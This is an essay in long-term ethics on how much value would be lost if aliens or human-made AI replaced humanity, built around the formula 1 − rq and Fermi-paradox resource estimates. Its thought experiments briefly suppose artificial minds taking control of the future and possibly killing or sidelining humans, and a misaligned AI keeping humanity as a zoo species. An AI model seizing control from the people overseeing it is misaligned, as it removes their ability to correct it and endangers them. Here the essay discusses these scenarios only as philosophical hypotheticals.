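# How much would be lost if aliens or AI with human-like values replaced humanity

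## What replacement is and what it could destroy

In the ethics of the long-term future, replacement means that humanity goes extinct or loses control of its future, and other intelligent beings use the resources humans would have used. If humanity went extinct without being replaced, nobody would use those resources. How bad replacement would be depends on what would be lost through human extinction and how much of it the replacements would restore. This question is part of existential ethics, the name the philosopher Torres (2025) uses in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* for the young field that studies whether and why human extinction would be bad or wrong.

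In a thought experiment we will call the plague case, a plague kills every human being. The Earth and the nearby stars lie unused for millions of years, until a civilisation that evolved elsewhere arrives and settles them. Its members have never heard of us, but they love their children, do mathematics, tell jokes and try to treat one another fairly.

In another scenario, the machine case, no plague comes. Humanity instead builds artificial minds that take control of the future and carry on much as we might have. This scenario doesn't specify what happens to the people alive at the time. The machines might kill them, keep them in comfort, or wait while they grow old without children.

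Humanity's successor is whoever takes its place, whether the successor evolved on another planet, evolved later on Earth or was made in a human laboratory. Humanity's potential means the best futures that humans and their descendants could still bring about. Judging from an impartial standpoint means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, so an alien's toothache counts as much as an equally painful human one. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, as a dog's do. The aliens in the plague case are moral patients by stipulation, but it is an extra assumption that the machines are, and someone could reject it while accepting everything else about the machine case.

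### Deaths, species, future

The plague kills some eight billion people, most of them with plans unfinished. It also ends the species *Homo sapiens* and may eliminate whatever good the future would have held. These losses are separate, though most discussions of extinction involve all three.

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species dies out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The deaths and thwarted plans are part of Going Extinct. The end of the species and the loss of the future are both part of Being Extinct. These two losses hardly need separating when nobody takes over, but they do under replacement, because the species can be gone for good while much of the future's value still comes about.

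The loss of the future could be by far the largest of the three. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that another ten million years of humanity could mean 500 trillion more people on Earth. Sagan assumed a steady population and lifetimes of a hundred years, so his figure implies about five billion people alive at any time. That is 62,500 unlived lives for each of the eight billion people the plague kills. Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never starts is a loss at all, and much of what follows depends on the answer.

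Each loss can occur without the others. Mass death, for example, can leave the species and its prospects intact. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom discusses the Black Death, the world wars and AIDS, and calls even the worst of such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they barely changed the total of human happiness and suffering and did not settle the fate of the species. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be far worse, but the survivors might rebuild. Derek Parfit therefore held, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that the step from 99 per cent dead to 100 per cent is much worse than the step from peace to 99 per cent dead.

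The species can also end without anyone dying early or anything of value being lost. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of *Homo sapiens* evolving until our descendants count as a different species, a change so gradual that no generation would notice it.

The future can also lose its value while people live on. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, gives the example of a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted. Such an AI might take power and create a future of almost no value, yet keep *Homo sapiens* alive as we have kept giant pandas. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves human bodies alive but removes people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.

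### Which replacements count as catastrophes

Much of the literature approaches these questions through existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention *Homo sapiens*. Machines that humans build are plausibly Earth-originating intelligent life, so even if they took over and killed every human, that life would not be annihilated, and whether its potential was curtailed would depend on what the machines did next. The aliens in the plague case come from elsewhere, so under this definition the plague is an existential disaster even if they later build exactly the civilisation we would have built. An intelligent species that evolved on Earth ten million years after the plague would count as Earth-originating, though it would owe little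 more to human civilisation than the aliens do.

Bostrom includes destruction by aliens among the existential disasters, which he sorts into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared. Bostrom classes "Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization" as a whimper because an intergalactic human civilisation would take a long time to destroy. Hostile aliens with better technology could conquer it, or their physics experiments could set off a collapse of the vacuum that spreads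 to us. He thinks an early encounter is very improbable and leaves the problem to future generations.

Bostrom does not discuss what the conquerors value or what they would do with the stars they took. That omission is reasonable in a catalogue of hazards, but it matters here because he describes a whimper as ending in the disappearance of the things we value. If the conquerors also valued friendship, knowledge and happiness, these would continue among them. Their conquest would then meet the general definition, since Earth-originating life would be gone, but it would not meet the definition of a whimper, the group to which Bostrom assigns it. Even hostile aliens might have such values, since an army that is merciless to its enemies can still treat its own people decently.

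Greaves gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as the extinction of the human species. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the worry. Second, if another kind of being became dominant on Earth, whether or not we made it, that need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, provided it had the intelligence and high capacity for well-being that made humans special. She adds that even replacement by machines without any experience might not be a catastrophe, if they went on to create great numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

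Greaves's amended definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She keeps "Earth-originating" because she argues that the end of life from Earth should still count as a catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation flourishes in some far part of the universe. What matters, on her view, is the absolute amount of value lost, not the share of some cosmic total.

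That seems right for aliens who would exist in any case. Aliens who would move into space that humans had left empty are harder to place, and the difficulty shows up in the broader definition Greaves goes on to build, which also covers disasters short of extinction. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if

V(as things stand) − V(given the event) > α × [V(as things stand) − V(given immediate, painless human extinction)]

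Here V is expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities, and α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90 per cent but accepts that 50 would also be reasonable. The bracket on the right is her measure of the value of humanity's future.

An example with invented figures shows how this treats the two cases. Humanity's future is worth 100 units, and distant aliens whom we never meet enjoy 500 units whatever happens here. In the plague case, other aliens would settle the empty region and produce 90 units there. In the machine case, no aliens are on the way, and the machines produce the 90 units. The example leaves out the suffering of the people who die.

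| | Plague case | Machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Value as things stand | 600 | 600 |
| Value given the event | 590 | 590 |
| Value given painless extinction | 590 | 500 |
| Loss from the event | 10 | 10 |
| Worth of humanity's future | 10 | 100 |
| Fraction lost | 100% | 10% |

The distant aliens drop out of the calculation, as Greaves intends. But the plague counts as an existential catastrophe and the machine takeover does not, even though each causes a loss of ten units. This is because successors who are already waiting lower the measured value of humanity's future, and the plague then destroys all of the little that is left. So when successors are waiting, the label "existential catastrophe" is a poor guide to how much is lost, and the absolute loss has to be worked out separately.

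Greaves also warns that the word "potential" in Bostrom's definition is a problem. If it means the value of the best future still possible, then hardly anything reduces it. A world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of overthrow would be a catastrophe, but the best future would still be possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the dictatorship doesn't count as a loss, because people acting that well would not keep it. "Humanity's potential" can still name what is at stake, but saying how much of it an event destroys requires probabilities.

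Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would be extinct if computers replaced us, even if they ran copies of human minds and could do everything humans can do. It would also be extinct if aliens replaced us. She concedes that who has these capacities may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but argues that it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. On her view, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for it to end. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by contrast, counts human-originating civilisation as surviving an AI takeover that killed every human being.

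Torres calls meanings like these narrow and broad, and points out that two people can both oppose human extinction while one hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to see it replaced. Both would oppose extinction by plague, but they would disagree about replacement by machines.

### What each view of extinction implies

Nearly everyone accepts that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts positions by what they add to it.

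On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, so the end of the species would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. An equivalence theorist would consider the plague about as terrible as an event can be and the aliens irrelevant, because nothing that happens millions of years later makes those deaths better or worse. The verdict on the machines depends on how they replace us. If they slaughter us, the replacement is as bad as the killing. If they persuade people by honest argument not to have children, and the last generation dies of old age, there is nothing to regret. If they kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning, the verdict depends on whether death harms the person who dies, which followers of Epicurus deny.

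Torres suggests that dying out would bring its own kind of suffering, because the last people would know that nothing comes after them. Knowing that like-minded beings would follow might comfort some of them, but others might feel insulted.

Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of their defenders condemn any killing to get there. David Benatar accepts only an extinction that comes about because people stop having children. On these views, replacement may be worse than extinction without successors. A pessimist who thinks that existence brings more misery than it is worth would mourn the plague's victims but welcome the absence of human life afterwards, and would regret the arrival of aliens with lives much like ours. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, anticipated this problem and hoped for an end to all life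 in the universe. Someone who wants humanity gone for the sake of the biosphere would instead judge the successors by how they treat other living things. Torres also counts people who want posthuman or artificial beings to supplant *Homo sapiens* as pro-extinctionist on the narrow meaning of "human". On the broad meaning, many of the same people are among the strongest opponents of extinction.

Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct can be bad in itself, beyond the harm of the dying. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although it would kill nobody. Replacement matters most on these views, but they disagree about it because they locate the further loss in different things. For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by their total well-being, the loss is all the happy lives that would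 have followed, and alien or artificial lives can add to that total just as human ones can. The argument that like-minded successors make the loss small starts from this view. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The aliens might finish that one, though they would start from nothing, while machines that we had built could start from our libraries. Another argument, that without humans nobody would act for moral reasons again, rests on the premise that humans are the only moral agents who will ever arise, which is false in the plague case.

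Some of the losses on Torres's list are harder for successors to make up for. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that our extinction would be a second death for everyone who has already died, since nobody would be left to remember them. Machines that kept our archives could remember a good deal, but aliens who arrived millions of years later, after our museums had crumbled, could do little to restore those memories. Anyone who values humanity for its own sake will see a loss in both cases, however well the successors live.

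## The argument that like-minded successors make the loss small

For someone who cares how much good the future contains, and not who enjoys it, the aliens in the plague case make a great difference. They might restore nearly everything that the plague took from the future. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. We should judge the value of the future from the impartial standpoint.
2. That value depends on what minds exist and how they live, whatever their ancestry.
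3. If humanity disappeared, successors would use most of the resources that humans would have used.
4. They would use those resources about as well as humans would have.
5. So humanity's disappearance would destroy little future value.

Premises 1 and 2 are ethical claims, while premises 3 and 4 are predictions. Premise 2 goes further than premise 1, since an impartial judge could still think human culture has value of its own. "Most" and "about as well" are vague, and the estimated loss depends on the numbers we put in their place.

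### Who has made the argument

In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok (2022) combines Peter Singer's concern for beings of every species with Parfit's concern for the distant future, and asks what follows if aliens exist. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Tabarrok argues that the difference between the two is small if we are confident that aliens will supply the future's value whether or not we destroy ourselves.

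Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023) measures the value of our future as the area under a curve that tracks humanity's value from moment to moment. In comments on the chapter the same year, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that such a curve leaves out what other civilisations would do if humanity were gone. Without saying that he held the view himself, he wrote that one could reasonably think that another technologically capable species has a 90 per cent chance of evolving on Earth after us, that aliens have a 90 per cent chance of settling the solar systems we would have settled, and that either would create a civilisation of similar value to ours. If aliens will settle the galaxy anyway, preventing our extinction changes "how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all".

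Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) turns the two predictions into research hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity founds one, and the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that ours would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. Together they imply the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that raising the chance that humanity founds a space-faring civilisation is worth little compared with improving the one it would found. Riché doesn't claim to have established either hypothesis, but thinks that if both hold, people who care mainly about the long-term future should give much less priority to extinction risks such as nuclear and biological weapons.

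### A formula for the loss

Suppose humanity's future would use an amount R of resources and produce value h per unit, so that it is worth Rh. Successors use a share r of those resources, the recovered share, and produce q times as much value per unit, where q is their relative value. Their future is worth rR × qh. Subtracting this from Rh and dividing by Rh gives

fraction of future value lost = 1 − rq

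| Recovered share r | Relative value q | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.08 |

When q is 0, a future with the successors is worth no more than an empty universe. When q is negative, they do more harm than good, for example by filling planets with miserable animals, and the loss exceeds 1 because an empty universe would have been better. The last row shows a gain. The argument allows for successors who are better than we are, and if they are good enough to make rq greater than 1, the future improves when they replace us.

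Modest shortfalls in both quantities combine into a large loss. Successors who use 80 per cent of the resources and do 80 per cent as well leave a loss of 36 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the loss is 51 per cent. Yet many people would call 70 per cent of the resources "most" of them, and perhaps even call doing 70 per cent as well "about as well". If successors are no better than us, r and q must both be at least 0.9 to keep the loss to a tenth.

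Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reach nearly the same expression. They take the value of preventing extinction to be the value of human space settlement minus p times the value of settlement by others, where p is the probability that others would settle space. They suggest lowering p to allow for others who start later and reach less of space. Dividing by the value of human settlement gives 1 − rq, with p in place of r.

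They also separate the good a civilisation produces from the bad, which shows how q could be negative without any malice. Suppose humans would produce 3 units of good and 2 of bad, a net gain of 1. Successors who produce the same total of 5 units, but with half the ratio of good to bad, would yield about 2.1 units of good and 2.9 of bad, so q would be about −0.7. With r at 0.9, the fraction lost would be 1.64. If the good in humanity's future only narrowly outweighs the bad, successors who are somewhat less kind than us could be worse than having no successors.

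One successor can also prevent another from using resources. If aliens with r = 0.9 and q = 1 followed the plague, the loss would be 10 per cent. In the machine case, machines that produce nothing of value might take all the resources before the aliens arrived, and the loss would be total. So the prospect of good aliens reduces the loss from a plague but not from a takeover by such machines. Riché therefore suggests research on giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, which would leave the resources for someone else if humans lost control.

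### Two chances of 90 per cent

MacAskill's figures give a value for r only if we also assume that either successor would use everything humans would have used. Each successor has a 0.1 probability of not appearing, so if the two are independent, the chance that neither appears is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. r is then 0.99, and with q at 1 the expected loss is 1 per cent.

Independence is doubtful, since both chances depend on how easily intelligence evolves. If it hardly ever evolves, we should expect neither another technological species on Earth nor aliens nearby. In the extreme case, Earth fails to produce a successor in exactly those worlds where no aliens come, and the loss is 10 per cent. The figures therefore fit any loss from 1 to 10 per cent, depending on how closely the failures go together. (It could even be zero, if one successor always turned up when the other didn't, but it is hard to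 think why that would happen.)

The chance of a new species on Earth also depends on what killed us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that some life would probably survive human extinction unless the cause was misaligned AI, some forms of nanotechnology or certain cosmic catastrophes. If no life survived on Earth, the 90 per cent chance of aliens would leave a loss of 10 per cent.

The plague case also involves a delay of millions of years, during which the planets are empty. If value comes from a flow of resources, such as starlight that is wasted unless someone uses it, r must be lower to account for the delay. MacAskill distinguishes this from a fixed stock of resources that a civilisation can use at any time, where a late start need not reduce the total.

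### A small share of a vast future

The formula gives the loss as a fraction, but even a small fraction of a very large future can be a large loss. One per cent of Sagan's 500 trillion future people is five trillion lives, or 625 for each person the plague kills. A total utilitarian who accepted all of MacAskill's figures would still have to consider the loss of that one per cent far worse than the deaths.

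This is a problem for Tabarrok's verdict on Parfit's wars. Counting each early death and each unlived life as one loss is crude but generous to Tabarrok. On that count, if the survivors of the smaller war would rebuild, the step from 99 to 100 per cent is still the worse one unless successors make up for all but about one part in 64,000 of the lost future. Tabarrok does say "confident", but the verdict would require extraordinary confidence.

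Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models the same point over time by comparing two ways of spending a million dollars. One is public health, which gains 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent pandemics, which slightly lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, but later events could cancel its benefit. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, some of these events are disasters that destroy civilisation anyway, and others are the evolution or arrival of a new civilisation where none existed. The model assumes that the research makes no further difference after any such event, so it treats a new civilisation as a full substitute for humanity.

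If humans would go on to settle other stars, the research has the higher expected value as long as the yearly probability of a cancelling event is below about 0.000135, which means an average wait of about 7,400 years. Preventing extinction could therefore be worth more than the public health programme even if a perfect substitute were likely to appear within ten thousand years. If humanity stayed on Earth, the yearly probability would have to be below about 0.000000012, an average wait of more than 80 million years. Tarsney chose his other assumptions to be unfavourable to long-term projects, and the result for an Earth-bound civilisation changes considerably when he relaxes them.

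The argument works better as a guide to priorities. If r × q is 0.99, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds only 0.01 per cent of the value of humanity's future, compared with 1 per cent if nobody would replace us. The value of improving a future in which humanity survives stays the same. MacAskill lists similarly good successors among the conditions under which raising the average value of the future matters more than making it last longer. Raising the average value can matter more even if extinction would mean the loss of trillions of lives.

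The formula also leaves out the harm to the people who die. The full loss from the plague is that harm plus (1 − rq) times the value of humanity's future, and no successor reduces the first term. Even if r and q were both 1, the plague would still kill eight billion people. If everyone in the machine case lived out a comfortable life, the harm to existing people might be close to zero, and the formula would cover nearly all of the loss that an impartial total utilitarian recognises.

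### Why the averages can mislead

Nobody knows r or q, so any estimate has to average over possibilities, and the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. The two differ by the covariance, which measures how far r and q rise and fall together:

average of rq = (average of r) × (average of q) + covariance of r and q

Suppose civilisations are equally likely to be common and like ours, with r and q both at 0.9, or rare and strange, with both at 0.1. Each quantity averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a loss of 75 per cent. The true expected loss is 59 per cent, because successors are more likely to appear in the worlds where they would be good. If civilisations are instead equally likely to be common and strange or rare and like ours, the averages are the same but the expected loss is 91 per cent.

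There are reasons to expect some link between the two, though its direction is unclear. Riché suggests that selection and convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar traits, might allow only a few kinds of creature to found a space-faring civilisation. If such creatures evolve often, civilisations will be common and alike, but if they very rarely evolve, civilisations may be alike but rare. Competition might also favour civilisations that care about expansion above all else, in which case those that recover the most resources would do the least good with them.

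The size of humanity's own future also varies with r. Expanding aliens would take resources that we could otherwise have reached, as MacAskill points out, so our future is probably smaller in a crowded universe than in an empty one. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that our future is worth 10 units in the crowded universe, where successors would replace all of it, and 100 in the empty one, where nobody would replace any of it. Extinction then loses nothing in the crowded universe and 100 units in the empty one. The expected loss is 50 units out of an expected 55, or 91 per cent, rather than the half that the average r of 0.5 would suggest. So someone who thinks there is an even chance that aliens would replace us may still have to treat extinction almost as if they wouldn't. Riché thinks crowded universes might deserve more weight than this under decision theories that take into account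 what exact copies of us elsewhere would do.

### If humanity's future would be bad

The calculations so far have assumed that humanity's future would be good. Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, doubts this. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he puts the probability that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. This figure leaves happiness aside, so it is not the probability that the future would be bad overall. His worries include settlers who spread wild animals to other planets, scientists who run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that can feel pain, and useful computer programs that turn out to suffer. He accepts that a humane civilisation might rescue suffering creatures on other worlds. But life on planets captures only a tiny part of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured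 much more could run so many more minds that total suffering would probably still rise.

In a 2021 critique that Riché quotes, Anthony DiGiovanni points to the growth of factory farming and the genocides of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but credits humanity with extending moral concern beyond the tribe and partly to animals. DiGiovanni also argues that disvalue is simpler than value. A very good future might require freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else together, whereas intense pain alone can make a future bad. Some suffering-focused views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so a future with a great many happy lives and a few horrific ones could be worse than nothing.

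It is unclear whether a future much like the present would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough model in which humanity spreads into space much as it is now, taking farmed and wild animals along. The future came out good when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their optimism on what future people, who will have powerful tools, will want. Those people's wishes for others might match what we would want after careful reflection, concern things we are indifferent to, or be the reverse of ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think reversal is by far the least likely, since very few of the things an agent could want are the exact opposite of what we want. They therefore expect far more resources to go into deliberately creating happy lives than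 miserable ones. Futures whose rulers want things we are indifferent to could still contain a lot of suffering as a side effect, but they expect the good futures to contain more net value than the bad ones contain net harm, because people would aim directly at value only in the good ones.

That seems a fair answer to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. It is much less convincing to someone who thinks happiness cannot make up for suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that human settlement of space could be bad on strongly suffering-focused views, but they add that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They guess that there is a 20 per cent chance the universe is already full of beings we should care about, that a quarter of altruistic effort would then go to relieving suffering, and that future agents would put 40 times as much effort into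 altruistic ends as into cruel ones. On these guesses, our descendants would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately caused. If they put only 10 times as much effort into altruistic ends, they would cause about twice as much as they relieved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the figures wild guesses, and the result offers little reassurance because it reverses so easily.

Like-minded successors reduce the stakes of extinction whether humanity's future would be good or bad. The loss from extinction can be written as V × (1 − rq), where V is the value of humanity's future. If V is −100, r is 0.9 and q is 1, the loss is −10. Extinction then prevents only 10 units of harm, because the successors would cause the other 90.

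A pessimist can have reason to want humanity to survive if its successors would be worse. In Tomasik's example, humane settlement from Earth would produce −0.5 units of value and alien settlement −1, so q is 2. Extinction is then worse than survival if the chance that aliens would come is above one half. But if there is an even chance that rogue AI or some other uncompassionate force takes over Earth and does as badly as the aliens, the expected value of settlement from Earth falls to −0.75, and the chance of aliens must exceed three quarters for extinction to be worse. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He still opposes fighting those who want to settle space, and would rather bargain with them for protections against suffering.

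Tomasik advises people who want to reduce suffering to work on making the future more humane if it happens, and to worry less about whether it happens. DiGiovanni says something similar. MacAskill's remarks support the same priority for people who expect the future to be good, provided that successors would be likely to replace us and would be about as good as us.

### Where the critics part company

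Some people reject premise 1, the demand for impartial judgement, because they think we may favour humanity as our own. Finneron-Burns rejects it by appealing to our kinship with other humans. Others accept impartial judgement but reject premise 2, that ancestry makes no difference, because they think the continuation of human life and culture has value from any standpoint.

Ord disputes premise 3, that successors would use most of the resources. In an answer to MacAskill that Riché quotes, he says we are more likely than not to be alone in the affectable universe, the part we could ever influence, though he considers the alternative quite plausible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz dispute premise 4, that successors would use the resources about as well. They suspect that what we would value after reflection depends partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are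 more likely than aliens to bring it about.

The four premises don't include the claim that humanity's future would be good, so suffering-focused critics can accept them all. Equivalence theorists can accept even the conclusion, because they don't count the lost future as a harm of extinction.

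## Whether anyone else would use the resources

To estimate r, the share of our potential resources that successors would use, we have to guess who else will ever reach them. The main evidence is that astronomers have found no alien signals or probes. The Ĝ survey also looked for the waste heat of very large civilisations in about 100,000 galaxies, and found none using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. This could mean that nobody else exists, in which case no aliens would replace us. But light from distant galaxies is very old, so we might not yet see civilisations that are far away or started recently, and they could still arrive long before the last stars burn out.

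### The chance that we are alone

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that we should not be surprised to see no sign of aliens. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the length of time a civilisation stays detectable. People who use the equation usually put in a single best guess for each factor.

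Using a single estimate for each uncertain factor can greatly understate the chance that the galaxy is empty. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If we set every factor to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. We would then expect about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the probability of none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

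Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges for the real factors to reflect current knowledge. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest. They set its median at a generous one origin per habitable planet and its standard deviation at 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The mean is high because of a minority of possibilities in which the galaxy is very crowded, and their estimates still give a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking into account our failure to detect anyone raises that chance to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on the evidence used. Hearing no signals from nearby stars hardly changes it, while the observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy gives the highest figure.

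The result depends mostly on our uncertainty about the origin of life. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 32 per cent, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of aliens. However, the Drake equation covers only civilisations that exist now, and others that could succeed us could also evolve later.

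### Civilisations that expand quickly

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. The paper assumes that life has to pass n "hard steps" to reach our level, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n at 6, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future.

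The proposed explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for evolving. If some civilisations expand very quickly and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take, then a civilisation that finds itself in an empty region must have evolved early.

Hanson and colleagues' model of expanding civilisations has three inputs. They estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history, and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from our not seeing any. Slow expanders would show up as large altered patches of sky, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and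 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The paper gives no value for r, but its model implies that r is high. Civilisations in the model keep expanding until they meet, so our neighbours would eventually take nearly everything we left.

Much depends on whether humanity really appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, our date is much less surprising. Hanson and colleagues answer that this objection assumes life can only follow a path like Earth's. Their own argument assumes that expansion visibly changes a region, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes. If machines can expand inconspicuously, the empty sky is weaker evidence that no one else is out there, and others may already have taken some of the resources we think of as available.

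### What our existence is evidence for

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden uses nearly the same ranges as Sandberg and colleagues but deliberately sets a lower median for the origin of life. He also adds the rate at which planets form and probes that travel between galaxies at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

The self-indication assumption makes the most difference. It is the principle that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so possible worlds with more observers like us become more probable. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible, but one implies a thousand times as many civilisations like ours. Given that we exist, that theory becomes a thousand times as probable as the other. This favours theories on which life is common. But if life were too common, someone would have reached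 us by now, so only a fairly narrow range of possibilities is left.

Finnveden simulated the spread of civilisations across that range. On average, others had already taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived. That 95 per cent does not count towards r because humans would not have used those resources anyway. Of the 5 per cent that we would reach first, others would have taken 64 per cent if we had never come, so r is 0.64. The rest would have stayed empty. Under different assumptions about planets, timing and speed, r stayed between about 0.5 and 0.8.

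Rejecting the self-indication assumption makes a much larger difference, as Tristan Cook shows in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). ("Grabby" is Hanson's word for civilisations that expand quickly and visibly.) Cook's model has eight uncertain inputs, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable and the fraction of civilisations that expand. Cook adjusts these inputs based on the current age of the universe, the age of the Earth and the absence of visible expanders.

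The main alternative to self-indication is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. A theory then becomes more probable if it makes us more typical, but not merely because it implies more civilisations. Cook also tries a method that weights each possible world by how much our choices would matter there, without assigning new probabilities. The table gives the results from Cook's middle set of starting assumptions.

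| Approach | Weight on our being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, among civilisations at our stage | 85% |
| How much choices matter, for a total utilitarian | 0.2% |
| How much choices matter, for an average utilitarian | 89% |

All four rows use the same astronomical evidence. The last two differ because an average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by average well-being, can change the average most when few others exist. A total utilitarian should act as if about 40 expanding civilisations would arise in a region the size of the affectable universe.

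Cook says that Hanson and colleagues implicitly assume self-sampling, but Cook reaches the opposite conclusion from the same assumption and suggests they may have made an error. We could have appeared early because expanding aliens set a deadline, but it could also be that planets around long-lived stars are not habitable, in which case aliens aren't needed to explain our early date. Someone who is certain that such planets can support advanced life should expect expanding civilisations in our future even under self-sampling.

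### Copies of ourselves

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché complains that researchers had estimated how common civilisations are but had hardly begun to work out what this means for priorities. Elsewhere in the same series, Riché uses the models to estimate r, treating Finnveden's as the conservative choice and Cook's as the best guess.

| | Conservative | Best guess |
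|---|---|---|
| Ignoring copies of ourselves | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Counting exact copies of ourselves | 64% | 84% |

The 84 per cent is approximate, since Riché got it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. But the gap between the rows comes from decision theory and is far too large to be measurement error.

Under causal decision theory, we judge an act by what it causes, whereas under evidential decision theory, we judge it by what we should expect to be true if we do it, including things it does not cause. The two theories usually recommend the same acts, but they can disagree if the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us. For example, a woman on Earth might be deciding whether to work on preventing pandemics while an exact copy of her faces the same decision on a planet far beyond our reach. Neither can affect the other, but if the woman on Earth decides to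 do the work, she can expect that her copy does too, so an evidential decision theorist counts the results on both planets.

The earlier example of two equally likely universes shows how this changes r. Humanity's future was worth 100 units in the empty universe and 10 in the crowded one, where successors would replace all of it. A causal decision theorist expects extinction to destroy 50 units out of 55, so successors recover only 9 per cent. Suppose civilisations arise more easily in the crowded universe, so it has 100 exact copies of us for every one in the empty universe. An evidential decision theorist counts 100 futures of 10 units each in the crowded universe. The expected total is 550 units, extinction still destroys 50, and successors recover 91 per cent.

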